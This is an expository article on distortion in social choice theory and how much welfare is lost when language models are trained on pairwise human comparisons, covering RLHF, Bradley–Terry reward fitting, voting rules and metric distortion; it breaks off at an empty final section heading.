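# Distortion bounds: how much welfare is lost when AI models are trained on human comparisons

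## What is distortion, and how do comparisons lose welfare?

Distortion is a measure from voting theory. It compares two outcomes for a group: the best one a decision-maker could pick by knowing how much everyone values each option, and the one a procedure reaches by knowing only which options each person prefers to which others. Researchers have recently applied the measure to language models, because the usual way of training them leaves out the same information. Developers show a person two answers to a prompt, ask which is better, and tune the model on many thousands of such picks. Each pick records which answer the person preferred but not how strongly, so someone who finds an answer slightly clumsy and someone who finds it dangerous each contribute one comparison against it.

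### Three users and two answers

A utility is a number for how much one person values one alternative, meaning one of the options to choose from. For a language model, an alternative is usually a possible response to a fixed prompt. The work on AI training puts utilities between 0 and 1. The welfare of an alternative is its average utility across the population of users. The choice can also be a lottery, which is a probability distribution over alternatives, and its welfare is the expected welfare of the alternative drawn. Lotteries matter here because a language model can respond differently to the same prompt each time, so its response distribution is a lottery.

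Cardinal feedback measures how strong a preference is, while ordinal feedback gives only the order. *Optimal social choice functions* (Boutilier, Caragiannis and colleagues, 2015) gives the usual reasons for settling for ordinal feedback. People find it hard to construct utilities and tedious to report them precisely, but most find comparing easy. For example, almost anyone can say which of two summaries reads better, but few could give one a precise value such as 0.62.

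Suppose three users care about two answers, A and B, as follows.

| | A | B |
|---|---|---|
| User 1 | 0.3 | 0.2 |
| User 2 | 0.3 | 0.2 |
| User 3 | 0 | 1 |
| Welfare | 0.20 | 0.47 |

Two of the three users prefer A, so a majority vote picks A, which has a welfare of 0.2. B has a welfare of 1.4/3, or about 0.47, which is the best achievable and 2.33 times that of A. Compared with B, A is better by 0.1 for each of users 1 and 2 but worse by a full point for user 3.

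Choosing B against the majority vote can also lose welfare. Suppose users 1 and 2 value A at 1 and B at 0, while user 3 values A at 0 and B at 0.1. The ballots are the same as before, two for A and one for B, but now A has welfare 0.67 and B has 0.03, so a rule that overrode the majority would be off by a factor of 20. A rule that uses only the ballots cannot distinguish the two populations, but it can limit the loss in both by choosing at random. A lottery that picks A with probability 2/3 and B with probability 1/3 has a ratio of 1.62 in the first population and 1.46 in the second. In each population, this is worse than choosing the better option but much better than choosing the worse one.

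The 2.33 is the loss in one population. The distortion of a rule is the worst such ratio over every population the rule might face:

distortion(f) = sup [ welfare of the best alternative / welfare of what f selects ]

Here f is the rule and "sup" (supremum) means the worst case. A distortion of 1 is perfect, and larger values are worse. For majority voting with unrestricted utilities, distortion has no upper limit. If users 1 and 2 value A at 0.03 and B at 0.02, the ratio is about 17, and it rises further as their utilities shrink. The classical theory therefore restricts utilities, most often by making each person's utilities sum to 1. Anshelevich, Filos-Ratsikas and colleagues (2021) show in their survey *Distortion in Social Choice Problems* that even then, a tied vote between two options can reduce welfare by a factor of 3. In their example, half the voters value each option at about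 1/2 and slightly prefer A, while the other half value B at 1 and A at 0. A rule that breaks the tie for A gets a welfare of about 1/4, when choosing B would have given about 3/4.

Ariel Procaccia and Jeffrey Rosenschein defined distortion in 2006. Follow-up work by Caragiannis and Procaccia describes a setting where the voters are cooperating software agents. Each agent could compute its exact utilities, but limited communication may rule out sending them all, so the agents vote instead, and distortion measures how much welfare this can lose. Boutilier and colleagues applied the idea to human voters, whose utilities may be implicit and who can do little more than rank the options. This second setting fits the people who rate chatbot answers.

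### How comparisons become a model

Those ratings are mostly used for reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). *Alignment as Jurisprudence* (2026) describes RLHF as the foundational alignment technique of the current era and says all the leading labs use it. *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (Ouyang, Wu and colleagues, 2022) gives a well-documented example, the InstructGPT models that OpenAI built from GPT-3. OpenAI first fine-tuned GPT-3 on example answers written by contractors. The resulting model is the reference policy, where a policy is anything that assigns each prompt a probability distribution over responses. Preference training then takes three steps.

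The first is to collect comparisons. OpenAI used a screening test to hire 40 contractors, who ranked model outputs for about 33,000 prompts. Developers commonly split such rankings into pairs. The comparison distribution, μ, is the distribution from which they draw the responses that annotators see. For InstructGPT, most of those responses came from the reference policy, and some came from later versions of the model.

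In the second step, developers fit a reward, a single score r(x) for each response x. The standard tool is the Bradley–Terry model, in which x beats y with probability σ(r(x) − r(y)), where σ(t) = 1/(1 + e^(−t)). Equal rewards give x a 50% chance of winning, a gap of 1 in its favour gives it 73%, and a gap of 3 gives it 95%. Developers then use maximum likelihood to find the rewards that make the recorded picks most probable, which is equivalent to minimising the sum of −log σ(r(winner) − r(loser)) over all comparisons. With only two responses, if x wins 75% of the time, the fitted gap is ln(0.75/0.25) = ln 3, about 1.10. Real systems use a neural network for r, so that it can also score responses nobody has compared.

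The third step changes the model itself. Developers search for the policy π that maximises

expected reward − λ · KL(π ‖ π_ref)

where π_ref is the reference policy and KL is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, the sum over responses y of π(y) · log(π(y)/π_ref(y)). It is zero when the two policies agree, and it grows as π puts weight on responses that were rare under π_ref. *Fine-Tuning Language Models from Human Preferences* (2019) already combined a learned reward with this penalty. One reason for it is that the fitted reward is accurate only near the kind of text it learned from. If nothing else constrains the policy, the best one has a closed form: π(y) is proportional to π_ref(y) · e^(r(y)/λ).

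The weight λ strongly affects how much the trained policy favours the response with the higher fitted reward. Suppose the reference policy gives two responses equal probability and their fitted rewards differ by ln 3. At λ = 1, the trained policy gives them probabilities of 75% and 25%. At λ = 0.1, the odds are 3^10 to 1, or about 59,000 to 1. Halpern, Micha and colleagues (2026), in *AI Alignment From Social Choice Perspectives*, warn that optimisation can magnify aggregation errors in this way, even when they look minor in the reward.

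Theorists often replace the penalty with a hard limit τ on KL divergence, then look for the policy with the highest expected reward among those whose divergence from the reference is at most τ. Gölz, Haghtalab and Yang (2025) prove in *Distortion of AI Alignment* that the two versions are interchangeable, since every policy that is optimal under a penalty is also optimal under a limit equal to its own divergence, and every policy that is optimal under a limit is also optimal for some penalty.

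Direct preference optimization (DPO; Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues, 2023) solves the closed form for the reward of a response, which is λ · log(π(y)/π_ref(y)) plus a constant that cancels when two responses to the same prompt are compared. Developers can substitute this expression into the Bradley–Terry likelihood and fit the policy directly to the comparisons, without a separate reward model or reinforcement learning.

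### One reward for many people

Both methods fit a single score per response to choices made by many people. If everyone had the same utilities and only made occasional mistakes, the mistakes would average out with enough comparisons. Halpern and colleagues point out that the standard approach treats annotators as interchangeable and their conflicts as noise around a common truth. When people really disagree, the fit settles the disagreement in a way nobody chose. Gölz and colleagues say that the fitted reward belongs to a "mythical" user, the one person whose utilities would best explain everybody's comparisons.

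Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell (2023), in *Distributional Preference Learning*, describe a hypothetical chatbot that advises high-school students on college admissions. Most of its users come from well-off families and mildly prefer answers that leave out the Pell Grant, a US aid programme for low-income students. The comparisons do not record anyone's income. Training on them makes the chatbot mention the grant less, which helps the majority slightly but badly hurts the students who needed to hear about it. This example has the same structure as the three-user vote.

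To study such losses, Gölz and colleagues apply the Bradley–Terry formula to each user separately. A user with utilities u prefers x to y with probability σ(β(u(x) − u(y))), where a higher inverse temperature β means that choices follow utilities more reliably. (Rafailov and colleagues use β for a different quantity, the KL weight λ.) At β = 4.6, a user who compares a response worth 0 with a response worth 1 picks the worse one about 1% of the time. The win rate of x over y is the average probability, across users, of preferring x to y.

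At β = 20, users 1 and 2 each pick A about 88% of the time and user 3 almost never does, so averaging their choices gives A a win rate of 59%. The fitted reward gap is then 0.35. Dividing by β gives a utility gap of about 0.018 in favour of A, which matches none of the three users, and their average utility is actually 0.27 higher for B.

At β = 5 the result reverses. Users 1 and 2 now pick A only 62% of the time, because their preference is weak and noise often outweighs it, while user 3 still picks B more than 99% of the time. A's win rate drops to 42%, so B correctly comes out ahead. Noise can therefore be useful, because weak preferences produce inconsistent picks, and the inconsistency carries some information about preference strength.

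How much a comparison reveals about the strength of a preference depends on the curve σ, which is steep in the middle and flat at the ends. At β = 20, a user with a utility gap of 0.3 picks the favourite 99.8% of the time, and a user with a gap of 1 does so almost 100% of the time. The two users look alike in the data, although one cares more than three times as much. Halpern and colleagues state the general result that, unless the curve that turns utility gaps into choice probabilities is a straight line, some pairs of populations produce identical win rates but differ in the welfare gap between the two responses. More comparisons of the same kind do not help, because they only make the estimates of the win rates more precise.

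### Distortion of a training method

In *Mapping Social Choice Theory to RLHF* (2024), Jessica Dai and Eve Fleisig proposed applying distortion to RLHF. They argued that research had focused almost entirely on generalising preferences to new outputs and had neglected how to aggregate them. They did not think the voting definition would transfer unchanged. An election has a short list of candidates, and voters usually rank all of them without noise. In RLHF the possible texts are endless, each evaluator sees only a handful, and choices are random. They suggested keeping the worst-case approach but applying it to the hidden weights people place on features of the text. For instance, a person may prefer both longer answers and answers free of gendered stereotypes, but care far more that the model learns to avoid stereotypes.

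Gölz and colleagues took a more literal route, in what they describe as, to their knowledge, the first systematic analysis. They fix one prompt and a finite set of possible responses, which sets generalisation aside. Users come at random from a population and choose by their individual Bradley–Terry models. A training method f turns n users' comparisons, a reference policy and a KL limit into a policy, and its distortion is

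distortion(f) = sup lim sup (n → ∞) [ max { W(π) : KL(π ‖ π_ref) ≤ τ } / W(f) ]

where W is welfare, which for f means expected welfare over the random comparisons, and the supremum runs over populations, reference policies and limits. Letting n go to infinity takes sampling error out of the account. What remains is due to the form of the data and to what the method does with them.

The numerator is the best welfare that any policy could reach within the same KL limit, so a method is not penalized for missing welfare that the limit puts out of reach. Gölz and colleagues reject comparing each trained policy only with policies no further from the reference than it is, because a method that returned the reference policy unchanged would then score a perfect 1. If the KL limit is loose enough not to bind, the numerator is the welfare of the best single response, since a lottery over responses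 can't have higher welfare than the best response in it. The problem is then again an election with noisy voters.

In later work, Oko, Ulichney and colleagues use this framework to re-examine RLHF (*Distortion of AI Alignment Revisited*), and *Groupwise Distortion Guarantees for Preference-Based Alignment* (2026) extends it from the whole population to groups of users.

### Why average utility is a low bar

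Gölz and colleagues present high average utility as a minimal requirement for a model that serves people with different preferences. Users must do well on average, with no added requirement of equal treatment or special care for minorities. Gölz and colleagues chose this standard because training on ordinal data doesn't guarantee even this much. The standard isn't minimal in a strict sense, since an egalitarian could accept a somewhat lower average to improve outcomes for the worst-off. But a method that loses most of the achievable average utility for some population still needs justification.

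Passing the test proves much less than failing it, because a method can maximize average welfare and still give some users nothing. Suppose nine of ten users value A at 0.6 and B at 0.5, while the tenth values A at 0 and B at 0.8. Average welfare is 0.54 for A and 0.53 for B, so a method that always answers A is optimal, with a ratio of exactly 1, even though the tenth user gets nothing. Halpern and colleagues give an example on a wider utility scale, where one response is worth 2 to everybody and another is worth 3 to half the users and 1 to the rest. The averages are equal, but Nash welfare, which multiplies utilities instead of adding them, prefers the first response, because for one user from each half the products are 4 and 3.

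Averaging also assumes that 0.3 means the same for every user. Boutilier and colleagues list such comparisons between people among the assumptions that do not hold in every setting.

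## How much is lost when people rank options exactly by utility?

The classical theory assumes that each voter ranks all m alternatives without error, always placing an alternative with higher utility above one with lower utility, however small the gap. A voter may rank two alternatives of equal utility in either order. Since the rankings contain no errors, there is no noise to average out, but there is also no error rate to indicate how strong a preference is.

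### Why utilities need a common scale

If utilities are unrestricted, rankings are almost useless for finding the option with the most welfare. The lottery in the three-user example picked A with probability 2/3 and B with probability 1/3. If only user 3 cares about the outcome, B has all the welfare but the lottery picks it a third of the time, so the ratio is 3. Flipping a fair coin between A and B ignores the votes, yet its ratio is never above 2.

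The same holds for more alternatives. A uniform lottery picks the best of m alternatives with probability 1/m, so its distortion is at most m. Boutilier and colleagues show that no rule can guarantee a lower distortion. Suppose every alternative is somebody's favourite. Any lottery gives at least one of them a probability of 1/m or lower, and the voter who ranks that one first may be the only person with anything at stake. Deterministic rules, which always choose a single winner, do even worse. Ge, Kehne and Vorobeychik (2026) note in *Optimized Distortion in Linear Social Choice* that none of them has bounded distortion without further assumptions.

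Researchers therefore put voters on a common scale. Under unit-sum utilities, each voter's utilities add up to 1, which Boutilier and colleagues describe as giving everyone an equal pool of points to distribute. Under unit-range utilities, each voter's favourite is worth 1, and some definitions also require the least favourite to be worth 0. A voter who finds ten alternatives equally good values each at 0.1 under unit-sum and at 1 under unit-range. These values reflect the theorist's decision about how much weight each person should have, not a discovery about the voter, and the size of the loss depends on that decision.

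### One winner: a loss of order m²

Plurality elects the alternative that the most voters rank first. Caragiannis and Procaccia (2010) show in *Voting Almost Maximizes Social Welfare Despite Limited Communication* that its distortion is at most m² under unit-sum utilities. The winner gets at least 1/m of the first-place votes, because m alternatives share them. A voter's favourite is worth at least 1/m to that voter, because the voter's m utilities add up to 1 and none is higher than the favourite's. The winner's welfare is therefore at least 1/m², and no alternative's welfare can exceed 1.

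Losses of this size can occur. Suppose each of ten alternatives is ranked first by a tenth of the voters, and the tie-break elects x. The voters who rank x first value all ten alternatives equally, at 0.1 each. Every other voter splits their utility equally between the same rival, r, and one other alternative.

| | Share of voters | Value of x | Value of r |
|---|---|---|---|
| Supporters of x | 10% | 0.1 | 0.1 |
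| Everyone else | 90% | 0 | 0.5 |
| Welfare | | 0.01 | 0.46 |

The ratio is 46. It is this large because 80% of voters list r second, and plurality does not count second places. The tie isn't essential, since one extra voter for x in a large electorate would make x the outright winner and barely change the numbers.

Caragiannis, Nath and colleagues (2017), in *Subset Selection Via Implicit Utilitarian Voting*, work out exactly how bad a deterministic choice can be for any given set of rankings. Suppose the rule elects x, and consider a rival r. The worst utilities consistent with the rankings are these:

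- Voters who rank x first value everything at 1/m, the least their favourite can be worth.
- Voters who rank r above x, with r in place k, value their top k alternatives at 1/k each and x at 0.
- The remaining voters put all their utility on a favourite that is neither x nor r.

The distortion is then the largest value, over all rivals r, of

1 + m · (sum of 1/k over voters who rank r above x) / (number of voters who rank x first)

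In the ten-way tie, this raises the ratio from 46 to 1 + 10 · (0.1 + 0.8/2)/0.1 = 51, because the tenth of voters whose favourite is r can value it at 1 instead of 0.5. Plurality can't lose more than that with ten alternatives. Caragiannis and colleagues also prove that the welfare of plurality's winner is never more than 0.5 below the best, and putting this into the formula gives a maximum ratio of 1 + m²/2 with m alternatives. With two alternatives the maximum is 3, which is the loss in the tied vote described earlier.

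Under every deterministic rule, worst-case distortion grows at least with the square of the number of alternatives. Anshelevich and colleagues show this with a set of rankings. With ten alternatives, eight are each the favourite of an eighth of the voters, and the other two, s and t, are each the second choice of half. If a rule elects s or t, voters may care only about their favourites, and the winner is then worth nothing to anyone. If it elects one of the eight favourites, that alternative's supporters all have the same second choice, say s. Half the voters have t in second place, so the formula gives a distortion of at least 1 + 10 · (1/2 · 1/2)/(1/8) = 21. For m alternatives this is 1 + m(m − 2)/4, so for large m, plurality's worst case is at most about twice that of the best deterministic rule.

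The bound grows with the square of m partly because each person's utilities sum to 1. Under unit-range utilities, everyone who ranks an option first values it at 1. At least 1/m of people rank the plurality winner first, so its average welfare is at least 1/m and the distortion is at most m.

### Why the Borda rule fails

The Borda rule uses much more of each ballot. With four alternatives, it gives 3 points for a first place, 2 for a second, 1 for a third and 0 for a fourth, and elects the alternative with the most points. This is equivalent to electing the alternative with the highest average win rate. Suppose three blocs of equal size vote as follows.

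| | Bloc 1 | Bloc 2 | Bloc 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| First | a | c | d |
| Second | b | b | b |
| Third | c | d | a |
| Fourth | d | a | c |

With one voter from each bloc, b gets 6 points and the others get 4 each, so b wins. But if every voter values their favourite at 1 and the rest at 0, b has a welfare of 0 while a, c and d each have 1/3, and the ratio is infinite. The ratio has no upper limit even when b's welfare is positive. If voters value their favourite at 0.99 and b at 0.01, it is 33, and it keeps growing as b's value shrinks towards 0. All of these utilities fit the unit-sum scale, and the first set also fits the unit-range scale.

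Procaccia and Rosenschein discovered that Borda has unbounded distortion, according to Anshelevich and colleagues. The denominator in Caragiannis and colleagues' formula is the number of voters who rank the winner first, so distortion is unbounded for Borda and any other rule that sometimes elects an alternative no voter ranks first. Copeland's rule, which elects the alternative that wins the most majority contests, is another such rule, because it elects b, which beats each of the others by two blocs to one.

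But b may be an excellent choice. If each voter values their favourite and b at 0.5, b has a welfare of 0.5 and the others have 0.17 each. Plurality has to pick a, c or d, so it loses a factor of 3 in this case. The most it can lose on these ballots is a factor of about 6.3, whereas electing b could lose an unlimited factor. Distortion measures only the worst case, so it favours plurality here, however plausible it is that people like their second choice.

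### Lotteries reduce the loss to order √m

A deterministic rule must pick one option, while a lottery can limit the worst-case loss by spreading probability across several. *Optimized Distortion and Proportional Fairness in Voting* (Ebadian, Kahng and colleagues, 2022) gives an example with three voters, who rank A > B > C, B > A > C and A > C > B. Plurality elects A, but B's total utility could be up to 2.5 times A's. The best lottery picks A 59% of the time and B 41%, and its distortion on these ballots is about 1.5. Boutilier and colleagues show how to compute the best lottery for any set of rankings by linear programming.

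Hedging becomes less effective as the number of plausible winners grows, and Boutilier and colleagues use this to prove that no rule can guarantee a distortion below order √m. Suppose there are 100 alternatives and ten equal blocs of voters, each with a different favourite. Any lottery gives at least one of these favourites a probability of 0.1 or less. Suppose its supporters value it at 1 and everything else at 0, while all other voters value every alternative at 0.01. Its welfare is 0.1 · 1 + 0.9 · 0.01 = 0.109, and every other alternative has a welfare of 0.009. The lottery's welfare is at most 0.1 · 0.109 + 0.9 · 0.009 = 0.019, so the favourite's welfare is at least 5.7 times as high. With m alternatives and √m blocs, the same argument gives a factor of at least √m/2.

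Boutilier and colleagues also propose a simple rule that comes close to this limit. Each alternative gets 1/k points from every voter who ranks it in place k, and they call the total its harmonic score. Half the time, the rule picks an alternative uniformly at random. Otherwise, it picks one with probability proportional to its score. The points are 1/k because, under unit-sum utilities, an alternative in place k can be worth at most 1/k to a voter, since the k − 1 alternatives above it are worth at least as much. An alternative's average score is therefore an upper limit on its welfare.

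The proof has two cases, depending on whether the best alternative's average score is at least √((ln m + 1)/m), which is 0.237 for m = 100. All the scores together add up to at most ln m + 1 per voter, or 5.6. If the best alternative scores at least 0.237, the proportional half of the rule picks it with a probability of at least 0.5 · 0.237/5.6, about 2.1%, which gives at least about 1/47 of its welfare in expectation. If it scores less, its welfare is also below 0.237, and the uniform half of the rule contributes an expected welfare of at least 0.5 · 0.01 = 0.005, which is again at least about 1/47 of the best. For any m, the distortion is at most 2√(m(ln m + 1)).

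A more complicated rule from the same work has a distortion of order √m · log* m, where log* m is the number of times one must take the logarithm of m to reach 1 or less. Because log* m is at most 5 for any m up to 2^65536, the remaining gap was tiny, and Ebadian and colleagues later closed it.

Their rule borrows an idea from electing committees. Suppose a committee of k alternatives is meant to represent the voters. If at least 1/k of the voters prefer some outside alternative to every member, they have a fair claim to one of the k seats. For some sets of rankings, every committee of a given size leaves some group with such a claim. A stable lottery avoids this problem by choosing the committee at random so that, for every alternative a, the expected share of voters who prefer a to every member is below 1/k.

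Cheng and colleagues proved in 2020 that a stable lottery always exists. They treat the choice as a game in which one player picks a committee and an opponent picks an alternative a. The opponent's payoff is the share of voters who prefer a to every committee member. By von Neumann's minimax theorem, it is enough to show that the first player has a good reply whenever the opponent's probabilities are known. The first player can draw k alternatives independently from the opponent's distribution. The opponent's pick is then one of k + 1 draws from the same distribution, so the chance that any given voter strictly prefers it to all the others is at most 1/(k + 1), which is less than 1/k.

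Ebadian and colleagues use committees of size √m, so with 100 alternatives each committee has ten members. Half the time, their rule draws a committee from a stable lottery and picks one of its members at random. The other half, it picks uniformly from all m alternatives.

1. Let w be the welfare of the best alternative. A voter who likes some committee member at least as much gets at least as much utility from the members combined as from the best alternative. For any other voter the shortfall is at most 1, because no utility exceeds 1.
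2. The expected share of these other voters is below 0.1, so the members' combined welfare is on average at least w − 0.1. A random member therefore has an expected welfare of at least (w − 0.1)/10.
3. A uniform pick has a welfare of at least 0.01, because each voter's utilities add up to at least 1.
4. The rule averages the two, and gets at least half of (w − 0.1)/10 + 0.01, which is exactly w/20.

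The distortion is at most 20, or 2√m in general. The harmonic rule guarantees at most 47, and no rule can guarantee less than 5.7. The proof uses only two facts about utilities, that none exceeds 1 and that each voter's add up to at least 1, so the bound also holds on the unit-range scale. The harmonic rule does considerably worse on that scale (order m^(2/3), apart from a logarithmic factor), because a voter can value ten alternatives at 1 each, so a tenth place no longer implies a low value. However, the harmonic rule is strategyproof, meaning that voters cannot gain by misreporting their rankings, and Ebadian and colleagues cite earlier proofs that any strategyproof rule must have distortion of more than order √m.

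They also show that no rule can guarantee distortion better than √m on the unit-range scale. In their construction, every voter has a different favourite, but groups of voters share a second choice. Any lottery must give little probability to at least one of these second choices, and the group that shares it may value it as highly as their favourites. *Computational Aspects of Distortion* (2026) accordingly describes the worst-case growth rates as well understood and turns to finding the exact distortion of a given rule.

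### Too many responses to count

All these bounds are weak for language models because m, the number of possible responses, is so large. A vocabulary of 50,000 tokens (the word fragments from which a model builds text) allows about 10^94 different responses of 20 tokens. The stable lottery rule would then guarantee only about one part in 10^47 of the best achievable welfare. Half the time, it would return a response drawn uniformly from all possible texts, almost all of which are gibberish. Ge and colleagues conclude that bounds of this kind have "little bite" in RLHF.

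Developers could apply the rules to a shortlist instead. With four candidate responses, plurality's distortion is at most 9 and the stable lottery rule's is at most 4. But these bounds are relative to the best response on the shortlist. If the shortlist omits better responses, the additional welfare loss can be arbitrarily large.

Ge and colleagues point out that near-duplicates add to the difficulty, because each one raises m and changes which utilities the normalisation allows. Suppose a user values response A at 1 and response B at 0. If we add a paraphrase of A that the user likes equally well, the unit-sum scale lowers the value of each version to 0.5. A user who cares only about B still values B at 1, and now has twice as much influence as the first user on the comparison between A and B, although nobody's opinion has changed. Language models can paraphrase almost any answer endlessly.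 Ge and colleagues avoid the dependence on m by assuming that utilities are linear in a limited number of features of a response.

### The preference for plurality

The theory's ranking of the rules was also hard to accept, because it put Borda and Copeland below plurality. Plurality counts only first choices and is vulnerable to spoilers. If 60% of voters prefer either of two similar answers to a third, but split evenly between the two, the third answer wins with 40% of the vote even though most voters rank it last. Borda and Copeland use the whole ranking and have long-standing arguments in their favour. Alipour and Goyal (2026) write in *Utilitarian Distortion Under Probabilistic Voting* that such counterintuitive findings have limited the theory's influence on the design of practical voting systems.

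There is also a good welfare argument for Borda. Boutilier and colleagues prove that if each voter's utility for each alternative is an independent random draw, uniform between 0 and 1, then the Borda rule maximises expected welfare for every set of rankings. The alternative a voter ranks in place k out of m has an expected utility of (m + 1 − k)/(m + 1), so with four alternatives the places are worth 0.8, 0.6, 0.4 and 0.2 on average, evenly spaced like Borda's points. In the three-bloc election, b, the choice with unbounded distortion, has the highest expected welfare, at 0.6 compared with 0.47 for each of its rivals. Real preferences are not independent uniform draws, but Boutilier and colleagues also found very low average distortion for Borda in experiments that included a real data set.

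Caragiannis and colleagues found a similar mismatch when they compared rules for choosing several winners. A rule that minimises the worst-case difference in welfare performed better on average than one that minimises the worst-case ratio, even when they measured performance by the ratio.

Borda's failure also depends on rankings being exact even when voters barely care about the difference. In the worst case, voters value b and two other alternatives at or near 0, yet all of them rank b second. Real people who hardly care about the difference would often rank one of the other two second, and b would lose points. Alipour and Goyal show that when rankings contain this kind of noise, Borda and Copeland have better guarantees than plurality.

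## Does structure in people's utilities lower the loss?

The worst cases so far depend on allowing any combination of utilities across voters. For example, a voter can value one alternative at 1 and the rest at 0, whatever the other voters think of them. Two lines of research restrict the utilities by placing people and alternatives in a common space, and both obtain distortion bounds that do not grow with the number of alternatives.

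### Distance as cost

In metric distortion, every voter and every alternative is a point in a space, and a voter's cost for an alternative is the distance between them. Voters rank alternatives from nearest to farthest, and the voting rule takes only these rankings as input. Its distortion is the worst-case ratio of the average cost of its choice to the lowest average cost of any alternative. Shah (2026), in *Improving Randomized Metric Distortion to 2.1441*, notes that this model needs no normalisation, because the shared space puts everyone's costs on one scale.

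Elliot Anshelevich, Onkar Bhardwaj and John Postl introduced the model in 2015 and showed that no deterministic rule can guarantee a distortion below 3. Suppose A and B are a distance of 1 apart, and one voter votes for A and a second for B. If the first voter is at A and the second is halfway between the two options, the voters' average distance is 0.25 from A and 0.75 from B. If instead the first voter is halfway and the second is at B, these distances swap. The votes are the same in both cases, so whichever option a deterministic rule picks can be 3 times as far from the voters, on average, as the other. A coin flip gives an expected average distance of 0.5, which is twice the minimum.

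The triangle inequality keeps the loss finite: a detour through a third point is never shorter than the direct route. Suppose a rule elects W, the best alternative is B, W and B are a distance D apart, and a share α of voters rank W above B.

1. Each voter who ranks W above B is at least D/2 from B. Otherwise the route from B to W through that voter would be shorter than D. The average cost of B is therefore at least αD/2.
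2. These voters pay no more for W than for B, and every other voter pays at most D more. The average cost of W therefore exceeds that of B by at most (1 − α)D.
3. The ratio is at most 1 + (1 − α)D/(αD/2), which simplifies to 2/α − 1.

The first step has no counterpart under unit-sum utilities, where a voter who barely prefers the wrong option may neither gain nor lose anything by getting the right one. Here, a voter who is nearly indifferent between two distant options must be far from both, so B's average distance from voters cannot be small if many of them are nearly indifferent.

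An alternative that beats every other by majority has α of at least 1/2, so its distortion is at most 3. At least 1/m of voters rank plurality's winner first, so α is at least 1/m and the distortion is at most 2m − 1, or 19 with ten alternatives. Borda has the same limit, because each voter who ranks W above B gives W at most m − 1 more points than B, and every other voter gives B at least one more point than W. W can therefore match B's total only if α is at least 1/m. This guarantee is weak, but Borda had none under unit-sum utilities.

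The winner under Copeland's rule either beats B or beats some alternative that beats B. Applying the bound twice gives 3 · 3 = 9, and a sharper argument lowers this to 5. In 2020, Gkatzelis, Halpern and Shah proved that some deterministic rule achieves 3. A simpler rule with the same guarantee, Plurality Veto, starts each alternative with one point per first-place vote. Voters then take turns removing a point from the alternative they like least among those that still have points, and the last alternative to lose its points wins.

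### Lotteries and limited information

Random dictatorship, which draws a voter at random and picks that voter's favourite, also has a distortion of 3. Moses Charikar and colleagues were the first to get below 3, reaching 2.753 in *Breaking the Metric Voting Distortion Barrier* (2023). The next improvements came in August 2026, when Fabian Frank and Qilin Ye independently reached 2.5, and Shah reached 2.1441. The current record is 2.1248, from *Stable Voting Rules on the Edge of Optimal Metric Distortion* (Cai, Frank and colleagues, 2026). No rule can do better than about 2.1126, so the question is nearly settled.

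The record rule generalises stable lotteries. If a voter prefers a challenger to a share r of a lottery, they prefer the challenger to both of two independent draws with probability r². Cai and colleagues replace r² with other increasing functions of r and search for the one with the lowest distortion. The main ideas in their analysis came from OpenAI's models GPT-5.6 Sol and GPT-6 Astra.

These rules use full rankings, while RLHF usually collects comparisons between pairs. The best possible guarantee depends on what the rule sees:

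| Information | Single winner | Lottery |
|---|---|---|
| Every voter's full ranking | 3 | 2.1126 to 2.1248 |
| Share of voters preferring x to y, for each pair | 3.1828 to 3.8284 | 3 |
| Majority winner of each pair | 5 | 4 |

The ranges in the second row come from *Improved Metric Distortion Bounds for Deterministic Weighted-Tournament Voting Rules* (Lin and Wang, 2026). A maximal lottery, which no other lottery beats in average pairwise comparison, achieves the 3 in that row. *Metric Distortion for Tournament Voting and Beyond* (2025) identifies Copeland as an optimal deterministic rule when only majority winners are known. Asking people to choose among three responses would also help. Cai and colleagues show that, given the share of voters who favour each member of every triple, a lottery can guarantee 7/3 (about 2.33), the best possible from such data.

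### Noise changes which rules look good

The classical results still rank random dictatorship (3) above Copeland (5), although random dictatorship discards everything but one person's first choice. Goyal and Sarmasarkar (2024), in *Metric Distortion Under Probabilistic Voting*, reverse this order by letting voters make mistakes. In their main example, a voter ranks x above y with probability

1/(1 + (distance to x / distance to y)^θ)

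where a higher θ means less noise. At θ = 2, a voter who is twice as far from y as from x ranks x higher 80% of the time. With many voters and θ = 2, the guarantees become:

| Rule | Exact rankings | Noisy rankings, θ = 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Copeland | 5 | at most 2 |
| Borda | 2m − 1 | a constant, whatever m is |
| Plurality Veto | 3 | at least of order m^(1/3) |
| Random dictatorship | 3 | at least 1 + √(m − 1)/2 |
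| Plurality | 2m − 1 | of order m |

Noise helps Copeland because it rules out the classical worst case. With two alternatives, W and B, half the voters in that case are at B, and the other half are midway between W and B and all vote for W. With noise, the voters at the midpoint split evenly, so W gets a quarter of the vote and loses. The worst-case ratio for two alternatives drops from 3 to 1.41.

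Rules that rely on first choices perform badly because many small chances of a mistake add up. Suppose 100 poor alternatives share one point at a distance of 1 from B. All voters but one stand exactly at B, and the last stands 0.1 from B and 0.9 from the poor alternatives. This voter ranks any particular poor alternative above B only 1.2% of the time, but ranks at least one of them above B 55% of the time. Random dictatorship rarely draws this voter, but when it does, it will probably choose a poor alternative, which is at least 0.9 from every voter. The expected total distance from the voters to the winner is about 6.5 times the minimum.

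Borda's constant bound holds only up to θ = 2. Above that, its distortion grows as m^(1 − 2/θ), which is √m at θ = 4, and the growth rate approaches the classical rate as the noise disappears.

For RLHF, the ordering of the rules is more informative than the constants. Goyal and Sarmasarkar make choices depend on the ratio of two distances, so a voter is as reliable choosing between distances of 0.01 and 0.02 as between 1 and 2. In the Bradley–Terry model used for reward fitting, choices depend on the difference, so the first choice would be almost a coin flip. Goyal and Sarmasarkar exclude that model because rescaling all distances would change the votes.

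### What the triangle inequality rules out

Metric distortion also makes a strong assumption about people. If one user likes x and y, and another user likes x, then the second user must like y as well. Suppose the first user is at distance 0.1 from both a formal reply and a joking reply, and the second is at distance 0.1 from the formal one. By the triangle inequality, the second user can be at most 0.1 + 0.1 + 0.1 = 0.3 from the joking reply. In reality, one person may be happy with either tone while another can't stand jokes. If the second user is at distance 1 from the joking reply and still 0.1 from the formal one, the first user's two distances must add up to at least 0.9, so the model can't represent a first user who is happy with both replies.

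A low cost ratio also does not imply a low welfare ratio. Suppose utility is 1 minus cost. Average costs of 0.9 and 0.99 differ by only 10%, but welfare falls from 0.1 to 0.01. Conversely, average costs of 0.01 and 0.03 differ by a factor of 3, but welfare is nearly the same, at 0.99 and 0.97. Ge and colleagues give this mismatch as a reason to work with utilities directly.

### Utility as a weighted sum of features

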